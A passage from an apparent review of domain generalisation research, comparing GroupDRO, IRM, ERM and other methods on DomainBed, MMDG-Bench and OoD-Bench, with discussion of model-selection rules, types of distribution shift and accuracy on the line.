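This inequality is also the only guarantee. If the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, its risk is at most the largest training risk. These are true risks, which can be higher than the losses on a finite training set. The inequality gives no bound for a domain that is not such a mixture.

In any mixture of Colored MNIST's two training domains, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of images. A classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two domains, while one that uses only shape has an error rate of 25% in both. The colour classifier therefore does better on the worst-case objective, measured by error rate, but it is wrong on 90% of images in the test domain.

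Dividing the training images by colour and label instead would solve the problem. This gives four groups, such as "red with label 0". Within each group, the digits have the same distribution in every domain, so the test domain is a mixture of the four. A classifier that uses only colour is always wrong in two of the groups, while one that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in all four, so GroupDRO would select the shape classifier. But someone would have to know that colour is the problem and record it for every training image.

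### What GroupDRO achieved with known shortcuts

Sagawa and colleagues grouped three datasets in this way. Their Waterbirds dataset places cut-out photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task was to predict hair colour, which is correlated with gender, from celebrity portraits. The MultiNLI task was to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue that the sentences contradict each other.

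The table gives accuracy on the worst group. "Equal sampling" means drawing from every group equally often, with no updating of weights.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image datasets, equal sampling alone provided most of the gain, so much of the benefit came from knowing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, and only GroupDRO helped. GroupDRO's accuracy over all test data was 1.4 to 3.5 points below ERM's. Sagawa and colleagues used accuracy on the worst validation group to decide when to stop training, so they also needed group labels for the validation data.

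These gains appear only when the network is kept from fitting its training data perfectly. If the loss is close to zero in every group, the exponentials are all close to 1 and the group weights hardly change. With standard training to convergence, ERM and GroupDRO both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, although both classified at least 99.9% of that group's training images correctly. A much stronger penalty on large network weights raised GroupDRO's score to 86.7% and lowered ERM's to 37.8%. When a network can't fit everything, ERM fits the rare group poorly, and GroupDRO counters this by giving that group more weight.

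Accuracy on small groups can still be lower at test than in training. On Waterbirds with the stronger penalty, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This gave small groups more weight and raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5%.

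The results are worse when the groups are the training domains and the test domain is new. In the DomainBed scores that Kim and colleagues list, GroupDRO averages 64.8%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. It trails by 2.9 points on camera-trap images and by 7.6 on DomainNet. These low scores are consistent with the theory, because a new camera site or drawing style is unlikely to be a mixture of the old ones.

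## Which methods beat plain training in a controlled comparison?

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. Each paper used its own network, tuning and ERM baseline. Even with the same network on PACS, the ERM results that Carlucci and colleagues collected differ by 6.2 points. A controlled comparison gives every algorithm the same network, data and tuning budget, so only the training objective can explain a difference in accuracy.

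### How DomainBed works

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under controlled conditions. The July 2020 version of their paper tests ERM and eight alternatives on seven image datasets. A later version covers more algorithms and has different scores, so figures from the two shouldn't be mixed. For example, ERM averages 67.0% in the July 2020 version but 66.6% in the DomainBed scores that Kim and colleagues list.

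The eight alternatives are IRM, GroupDRO, MLDG, Mixup and four alignment methods (DANN, CDANN, CORAL and MMD). Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | Three levels of agreement between colour and label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | Digits turned by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° |
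| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four collections of photographs |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four camera-trap sites |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |

On the two digit datasets, every algorithm trains a small convolutional network. On the other five, every algorithm starts from ResNet-50, a larger network pre-trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and trains on images with random crops, flips, colour changes and a 10% chance of conversion to greyscale.

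For each algorithm and each held-out domain, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split every domain at random into 80% and 20%. The larger parts are for training and final testing, and the smaller parts for choosing between models.
2. Draw 20 random settings of the hyperparameters and train a network with each.
3. Pick one setting with a fixed selection rule, and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
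4. Repeat the whole study three times with new splits, new starting weights and new hyperparameter draws.

The last step is stricter than the usual practice of rerunning one tuned model, because it also captures luck in the hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in total.

### Three rules for choosing a model

In ordinary machine learning, a developer picks the model that does best on held-out examples from the distribution it will face. Those examples aren't available in domain generalisation, so any rule for selecting a model has to rely on an additional assumption. DomainBed compares three selection rules.

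**Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled 20% splits of the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains closely enough for Ben-David and colleagues' bound to be useful.

**Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** holds out each training domain in turn, trains a network on the others, and averages the accuracies on the held-out domains. It then retrains on all the training domains with the hyperparameters that gave the highest average. This method treats training and test domains as draws from one population and aims for good average performance across it.

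**Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the 20% split of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmark, since a real user has no such data, but it shows whether any of the 20 settings produced a good model. They evaluate each setting on the test domain only once, at the final checkpoint, which prevents early stopping based on test data. Oracle scores can be too high because they use test data, or too low because the limit of one evaluation per setting rules out further tuning.

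These are the July 2020 averages over all seven datasets:

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Cross-validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
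| CDANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No algorithm beats plain training (ERM) by a full point under any model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, only CORAL and Mixup score higher than ERM, by 0.2 and 0.1 points respectively.

The selection rule affects accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. On Terra Incognita, ERM's accuracy is 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with oracle selection from the same trained networks, a difference of 5.5 points. Under training-domain validation, the accuracies of all nine algorithms on that dataset differ by at most 3.2 points.

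### IRM's score on Colored MNIST under each rule

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to demonstrate IRM, so a fair test should at least reproduce IRM's advantage on that dataset. Whether it does depends on the model-selection rule. The table gives the July 2020 accuracy averaged over the three held-out domains, and the accuracy with only the reversed domain held out, where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of images.

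| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

Only holding out the reversed domain reproduces the original test. When either of the other domains is held out, the training data includes the reversed domain, and colour predicts the label correctly in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. Shape does so in 75%, so ERM learns to use shape on its own. Under training-domain validation, every algorithm scores between 71% and 74% in those two rounds.

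When the reversed domain is held out, training-domain validation selects against the kind of network IRM is meant to find. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so the rule picks a network that uses colour, even when the search has also produced one that ignores it. The oracle result shows that the search did produce such a network, with 65.2% accuracy, among the same 20.

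Cross-validation fails for a different reason. With the reversed domain held out for testing, only two domains remain for training. Holding out one of those for validation leaves a single training domain, where IRM reduces to ERM. A model that relies on colour also scores well on validation in both domains.

In the other two rounds, the relationship between colour and label reverses between the training domain and the validation domain. A network that relies on colour then scores 10% to 20% on the validation domain, below the 50% scored by a network that has learned nothing. The rule therefore probably favours settings under which the network learns very little, which would explain why ERM and IRM score only 46% to 50% in rounds where they could reach 73%.

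Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting its hyperparameters, and that whoever proposes the algorithm should specify that rule. One rule they review, suggested by Krueger and colleagues, is to choose the hyperparameters that work best across the domains of another dataset, which helps only if the two datasets are related. Another is to select the model with the lowest training loss, including the method's own penalty. As described earlier, that rule works badly for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST.

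### What the averages hide

An average over seven datasets can hide large differences between algorithms. Rotated MNIST reveals almost no differences, because all nine algorithms score between 97.9% and 98.1% under training-domain validation. Colored MNIST adds little under that rule, for the reasons above. The table therefore covers the other five datasets, showing each algorithm's July 2020 accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points, under the same validation rule.

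| Algorithm | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | +0.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
| GroupDRO | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| Mixup | +0.3 | −1.4 | +1.5 | +1.7 | −1.6 |
| MLDG | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| CORAL | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| MMD | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 | −1.8 |
| DANN | +1.3 | −1.1 | −2.1 | +1.2 | −2.8 |
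| CDANN | +0.8 | −2.9 | −1.9 | +0.4 | −2.3 |

Many of these differences are no larger than their uncertainty. MMD leads by 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, for instance, but its own score has a standard error of 1.4 points. The clearest differences are on DomainNet, the largest dataset, where IRM and GroupDRO score well below plain training. Those losses account for most of each method's overall deficit. CORAL comes closest to a consistent improvement, with small gains on four of the five datasets.

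The oracle column in the table of averages is also misleading for IRM. IRM's 0.3-point lead over ERM comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it beats ERM by 11.7 points. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. MMD's leads under the oracle and under cross-validation also disappear without Colored MNIST.

Averaging over the domains of one dataset also hides differences between them. At one camera site, Mixup reached 60.6% and ERM 50.8%, but at another Mixup scored 35.2% and ERM 37.6%. A biologist with one new camera will get the accuracy for that site rather than the average.

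### Objections to DomainBed

Twenty trials may be too few for the methods with more settings. For ERM with ResNet-50, the search covers four hyperparameters: learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout. IRM adds the penalty weight $\lambda$, drawn between 0.1 and 100,000, and the number of steps before the penalty takes full effect, drawn between 1 and 10,000, both evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that IRM works only when $\lambda$ is above 10,000 and the delay is between 100 and 1,000 steps. One draw in 24 then meets both conditions, and the chance that all 20 draws miss is

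$$\left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{20}\approx 0.43 .$$

DANN has even more settings to tune. But on Colored MNIST, 20 draws were enough for IRM to reach 65.2% under the oracle, so it failed under the other two rules because they selected the wrong networks. A longer search would not have fixed that. The objection that the search was too short is stronger for the natural images, where IRM or DANN could have a good setting that no draw came near.

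The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, which consists of labelled photographs, so photographs are hardly an unseen domain for them. In the July 2020 results on PACS, ERM scored 97.8% with photographs left out of training and 79.1% with sketches left out. All the algorithms started from the same weights, which keeps the comparison fair, but good initial features may leave them less to improve. The result therefore applies to fine-tuning a pre-trained network and may not hold for one trained from scratch. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defend pre-training as realistic, arguing that a ban on modern techniques would make experiments easier to run but less like actual use.

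"Plain training" in DomainBed is also less plain than the name suggests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe altering the training images as a way of removing features. A network that sees the same dog in colour and in grey has less reason to rely on colour, so the alterations build in an assumption about what may change. With these alterations, a larger network and careful tuning, ERM beat the best earlier published result on each of four datasets:

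| Dataset | Best earlier result | DomainBed's ERM, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% | 67.5% |

In DomainBed, ERM also had more training images on Rotated MNIST than earlier methods did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that this comparison doesn't refute the older papers, because the older methods might have improved with the same techniques. DomainBed applied those techniques to the eight alternatives it tested, and on average these methods improved about as much as ERM did. MLDG, for example, scored 70.0% on PACS with AlexNet in its own paper and 84.8% in DomainBed. Changing the network and training recipe added about 15 points, while MLDG had originally gained 2.8 points over ERM.

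Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the datasets, because someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. Nobody knows whether a network that has never seen a cartoon could do much better than the scores above, and DomainBed has no upper limit to compare them with.

### MMDG-Bench: video, sound and vibration

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compares methods for data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets, and required training 7,402 networks. It does not include IRM.

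The datasets cover three tasks. For action recognition, EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions filmed in three kitchens, and HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. For fault diagnosis, HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of a motor under four operating conditions. For sentiment analysis, there are three collections of video clips with audio and text, and each collection is one domain.

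Dong and colleagues ran each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, about half of DomainBed's search budget, and used training-domain validation to choose between them. They also trained a reference model directly on data from the test domain, which they call the "oracle". This differs from DomainBed's oracle selection, which uses test-domain data only to choose among models trained on other domains.

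| Dataset and inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78% | 64.87% (MBCD) | 71.05% |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.93% | 70.95% (MOOSA) | 92.81% |
| HUST Motor, vibration and sound | 69.90% | 78.23% (MOOSA) | 99.87% |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.63% | 66.60% (MOOSA) | 75.22% |

The best method closes about 45% of the gap between ERM and the reference model on EPIC-Kitchens, 28% on HUST Motor, and roughly 10% on HAC and in sentiment analysis. On HAC, a gap of nearly 22 points remains. These networks can clearly perform better with the right data, so the low scores aren't simply due to the task being too hard.

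The best method beats ERM by less than a point on sentiment analysis and by 4 to 6 points on EPIC-Kitchens, depending on which inputs the networks receive. On fault diagnosis, MOOSA beats ERM by 8.3 points. Dong and colleagues describe the gains as marginal, which is accurate for sentiment analysis but not for fault diagnosis.

However, these leads are for whichever method scored best on the test data, and that method changes with the task. MBCD, which trains a model against an averaged copy of itself, comes first on EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, but last on HUST Motor, with 69.14%, and 3.3 points below ERM in sentiment analysis. GMP, which adjusts the gradients of each kind of input, ranks in the middle in action recognition and second in fault diagnosis.

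A user who had to choose one method in advance could still have done better than ERM. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each have a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten settings with several training domains. Eight of these settings are the four combinations of inputs on each of the two action datasets, and the other two are fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. The gains range from 0.4 to 8.3 points. No algorithm did this well against ERM in DomainBed, although the ten settings share data and the main results include no measure of spread. JAT trains its features against domain classifiers, as DANN does, so alignment may help more here than it did on DomainBed's images.

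The fault-diagnosis result is the most convincing single gain, because MOOSA improved on ERM under all four operating conditions, by 6.8 to 9.1 points. MOOSA adds self-supervised tasks, including a jigsaw puzzle that mixes pieces from the different inputs. The fault-diagnosis networks are small, whereas the action-recognition networks start from weights pre-trained on large video and audio collections. This might leave a special objective more room to improve fault diagnosis, but the task and the kind of shift also differ, so the benchmark can't isolate the reason. Under the hardest condition, MOOSA still reached only 51.1%, compared with 99.8% for the reference model.

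Accuracy on the same motors depended heavily on the number of training domains. When the methods trained on a single operating condition, their accuracy in one severe transfer fell to between 1.8% and 18.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress with several training domains may come from the domains' broader coverage rather than from the algorithms.

The more accurate methods also did not always do better on other measures. SimMMDG dropped from second place to seventh on HAC when the inputs were corrupted. CMRF ranked last at assigning lower confidence to its mistakes. Given one correct and one wrong prediction, its confidence was higher for the correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ERM. Someone who plans to send uncertain cases to a human might therefore prefer ERM to a more accurate method.

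### The same test with foundation models

Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP, from 2021, and Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 language model that accepts images. Neither was trained on the benchmark's domains. On HAC, the largest CLIP model scored 91.08%, about 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the reference model's 92.81%. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best of the five models tested scored 39.71%, far below ERM's 59.78%.

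This part of the study doesn't control for training data, because CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, which probably include many cartoons and animals. Still, on HAC, replacing the pre-trained starting point gained about ten times as much as replacing ERM with MOOSA. But the web images evidently did not prepare these models to distinguish similar kitchen actions, and the models cannot directly process vibration signals. More recent models may do better on the kitchen videos.

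### IRM and ERM in method papers from 2026

IRM remains a standard baseline in new papers, but the scores they report for it vary widely. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* lists scores for IRM and plain training on four DomainBed datasets, with ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) use PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and keep its pre-trained weights fixed. The table compares their averages with those from DomainBed for the same datasets.

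| Source | Datasets | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, July 2020 | PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita, DomainNet | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | The same four | 59.8% | 52.2% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, July 2020 | PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| Behnam and Wang | The same three | 64.3% | 64.3% |

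IRM has no clear advantage in any of the four comparisons, and its deficit ranges from zero to 7.6 points. The largest deficit is uncertain because the ERM and IRM scores may come from different runs. The mixture-of-experts paper's ERM scores for the individual Terra Incognita sites match the July 2020 DomainBed scores to the decimal, including the error bars, so they may have been copied. The same paper reports 20.5% for MMD on DomainNet, about half the 39.4% in the July 2020 results. That gap between two runs of the same method is larger than almost any gain reported in this field.

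Authors who run their own baselines also have little reason to tune them as carefully as their own method. The safest comparisons in such papers change one thing at a time. The mixture-of-experts paper proposes MESSI, which distributes each image among six small sub-networks and aligns a class only between domains that share a sub-network. On PACS, with the same pre-trained transformer, ERM scored 86.2% and MESSI 90.9%. The same sub-networks without alignment scored 89.1%, so the architecture accounted for 2.9 of the 4.7 points gained.

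Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, chooses during training whether to enforce alignment, class-wise alignment or IRM's condition. With fixed features, it beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they used test-domain accuracy to choose the penalty weight. When they trained the whole network on the other PACS styles and tested it on photographs, ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and SaCRL 95.0%. They point out that photographs resemble ImageNet, which leaves little room for improvement. This test therefore can't show whether the gains on other styles would remain if the whole network were trained.

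Behnam and Wang's Colored MNIST results show that even the standard demonstration is fragile. On the reversed domain, ERM scored 27.2% and IRM 21.3%, with standard deviations of 11 and 13 points across five runs. IRM had scored above 65% both in its original paper and in DomainBed under the oracle. Behnam and Wang searched penalty weights only between 0.5 and 5. If that range also applied to IRM, its penalty was thousands of times weaker than in some earlier successful runs. SaCRL did best, with 45.2%, but a model that always gives the same answer would be right about half the time.

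## Does the best method depend on the kind of shift?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that well-tuned ERM did about as well on average as the specialised methods in DomainBed. But a method could match ERM on average while doing better on one kind of shift and worse on another. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in *OoD-Bench*, which separates two kinds of shift and compares 16 algorithms, including ERM, on datasets of each kind.

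### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Diversity shift means that some features occur only in the training data or only in the test data. For a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the pencil lines of a sketch are a new feature. Correlation shift means that the same features occur in both, but their link to the label changes, as it does for colour in Colored MNIST. The distinction remains in use; for example, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

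To measure the two shifts, let $z$ be a feature that doesn't determine the correct label, such as drawing style or colour. It has distribution $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test. Let $S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $T$ the values that occur in both. Ye and colleagues define

$$D_{div}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{cor}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

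The first formula averages the share of training data with features absent from the test data and the share of test data with features absent from training. If 10% of training images contain cacti that never appear at the new site, and 30% of images from the new site contain snow that never appears in training, $D_{div}$ is 0.2. The second formula adds up how much the label probabilities change for each shared feature, and its square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain.

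Suppose colour disagrees with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images, and red and green are equally common in both. A red image then has label 1 with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8 between training and test, so $D_{cor}=0.8$. $D_{div}$ is zero because both colours are equally common in both domains.

Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues estimate the measures in three steps.

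1. They train a network to tell from an image and its label which domain the example came from. Each class appears equally often, which removes label shift.
2. They take eight features from this network and estimate how common each combination of values is in each domain.
3. They assign combinations that are almost absent from one domain to $S$ and the rest to $T$, then compute both integrals from 10,000 random samples.

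For the colour example, this gave a correlation shift of 0.67, which is below 0.8 probably because the network's features also include the digit's shape. For colour and shape together, with the dataset's usual label noise, the formula gives 0.65. When the test digits were blue instead, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift was zero.

Ye and colleagues suggest using the estimates to choose an algorithm. But the first step needs labelled examples from the test domain, which users of domain generalisation don't have. The method can classify a benchmark, but a hospital can't use it to learn what to expect from its next site.

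### Where the standard datasets fall

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Most of the datasets have mainly one of the two kinds of shift. Of the five that DomainBed also uses, only Colored MNIST has mainly correlation shift, so DomainBed's averages largely measure performance under diversity shift. For Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with an error of 0.80. The estimate is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and too uncertain to use.

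A dataset can have spurious correlations even if its correlation shift is zero. Because $\sqrt{pq}$ is never more than the average of $p$ and $q$, diversity shift and correlation shift can't add up to more than 1. Terra Incognita has a diversity shift of 0.92, so its correlation shift can be at most 0.08. The scenery that a classifier relied on at familiar cameras is gone at a new one, and this counts as a new feature rather than a changed correlation.

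The ImageNet-V2 result is surprising because the dataset's photographs look almost the same as those in the original ImageNet. Ye and colleagues think the estimate partly explains why models are still less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

### Which algorithms beat plain training on each side

Ye and colleagues tested the algorithms on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift. They built the correlation-shift datasets so that a known link in the training data weakens or reverses in the test data. In their version of NICO, for example, the training images mostly show animals in forests or on grass and vehicles on snow or beaches, and the test images swap these settings. In CelebA, hair colour matches gender in 92% to 96% of training images but only half of test images.

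They used the same search budget as DomainBed but a smaller network, ResNet-18, or a simpler one for Colored MNIST. An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the total score on each side for selected algorithms.

| Algorithm | Diversity score | Mean accuracy, diversity datasets | Correlation score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
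|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| V-REx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| DANN | −2 | 69.6% | −3 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% |

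Three algorithms have positive scores under diversity shift: MMD, RSC and SagNet. RSC repeatedly switches off the features a network relies on most, and SagNet trains the network to ignore image style. V-REx and GroupDRO have positive scores under correlation shift. No algorithm has a positive score under both kinds of shift.

This pattern is weaker than the scores suggest, because the score does not measure how large a difference is. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so CORAL gets a score point there for a lead of 0.1 percentage points. MMD's score of +2 includes leads of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on three datasets and a deficit of 4.3 on Terra Incognita. Only RSC has a higher mean accuracy than ERM on the diversity datasets, by 0.6 percentage points.

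Under correlation shift, the positive scores for V-REx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, only RSC beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error. It did so on NICO, and it had also done well under diversity shift. MMD's 50.7% on Colored MNIST is about what a network would score by always giving the same answer.

Ye and colleagues also selected models differently for the two kinds of shift. They used training-domain validation on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, but test-domain data on Colored MNIST and CelebA. In DomainBed, IRM led on Colored MNIST only when models were selected using test-domain data. The selection rules may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between kinds of shift.

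In a test on ImageNet-V2 of methods that don't need several training domains, ERM reached 32.4% accuracy, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. This fits the prediction that methods suited to diversity shift do worse under correlation shift, but the test covered only three such methods.

### What helps when researchers control the shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, made the comparison with more control over the data. They treat an image as having several attributes, one of which is the label, and create a shift by changing how often attribute values occur together. In the test data, all combinations of the chosen attributes are equally common. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on four synthetic datasets and two real ones, Camelyon17 and the camera-trap collection iWildCam.

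| Shift | Example, with shape as the label | What worked most consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most training ellipses are blue and most hearts red | Learned augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Very few training shapes are red | Pre-training |
| Unseen data | No training shapes are red | Pre-training and standard augmentation |

Augmentation means training on altered copies of images. The standard kind uses crops, flips and colour changes chosen by hand. The learned kind used CycleGAN, which trains networks to convert images from one attribute value to another, such as turning a blue ellipse red. This can supply combinations that the training data lack, but it requires labels for the attribute that causes the trouble. The spurious-correlation test also included some training images without the correlation, which made it easier than Colored MNIST.

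Wiles and colleagues concluded that specialised domain generalisation algorithms, including IRM, CORAL and DANN, brought limited improvements and were rarely much better than hand-chosen augmentation. DANN generally did best among the more complex approaches, and the clearest gains came under low-data drift and unseen data. Shape and colour are related in the spurious-correlation test, so alignment conflicts with accuracy there, which may partly explain these results.

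Wiles and colleagues' claim of progress over ERM doesn't contradict DomainBed. The gains they emphasise come from pre-training and augmentation, which DomainBed's ERM baseline also used.

Even these depended on the data. Pre-training didn't help on iWildCam or on Camelyon17, where augmentation or DANN did best. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. On one dataset, every method generalised perfectly when colour was the label and shape was the unseen attribute, but not when the roles were reversed. Choosing a method therefore requires knowing which attribute changes, as well as that the shift involves unseen data. The researchers recommend trying simple augmentations that match the expected change, learning the augmentation if those fail, and using pre-training.

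### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models instead of methods, plotting each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy after a shift. The two were strongly correlated for variants of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photograph collections, satellite images and camera-trap images. The correlation held across architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and training times, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17.

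If the points lie near a rising line, the way to improve accuracy in a new domain is to improve it in the old ones. This seems to conflict with the cow and camel example.

A small calculation shows when a spurious feature helps in a new domain and when it does harm. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. A stable feature has mean $y$, and a spurious feature has mean $ay$, where $a=1$ in training and may differ at test. Both have variance 1. A model adds the stable feature to $w$ times the spurious one and predicts the sign of the total. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, its accuracy is

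$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+wa}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

| Weight $w$ on the spurious feature | Training domain, $a=1$ | Weaker link, $a=0.8$ | No link, $a=0$ | Reversed link, $a=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The line rises with the weaker link, because the models that use the spurious feature most are the most accurate in both domains, and falls when the link is absent or reversed. The model with $w=1$ is more accurate than the one that ignores the spurious feature whenever $a$ is above about 0.41, so the link can lose more than half its strength before ignoring the feature becomes the better choice.

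### Benchmarks on which spurious features help

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the standard benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that if accuracy in and out of distribution rises together, the dataset doesn't contain a shift that penalises reliance on spurious features, so it can't measure the value of removing them. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition for a reliable test was that spurious correlations reverse at test time or that their signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the calculation above, this condition holds for the model with $w=1$ when $a$ is below 0.41.

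Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they classify those datasets as misspecified for testing this reliance and list only a few as suitable. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

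The training domains matter as much as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results on Colored MNIST with a fourth domain added. Accuracy on the worst domain remained far below the median when colour mostly agreed with the label in the added domain, but moved much closer to the median when colour disagreed. This is because the training data then included a domain where colour disagreed with the label, whichever domain was left out.

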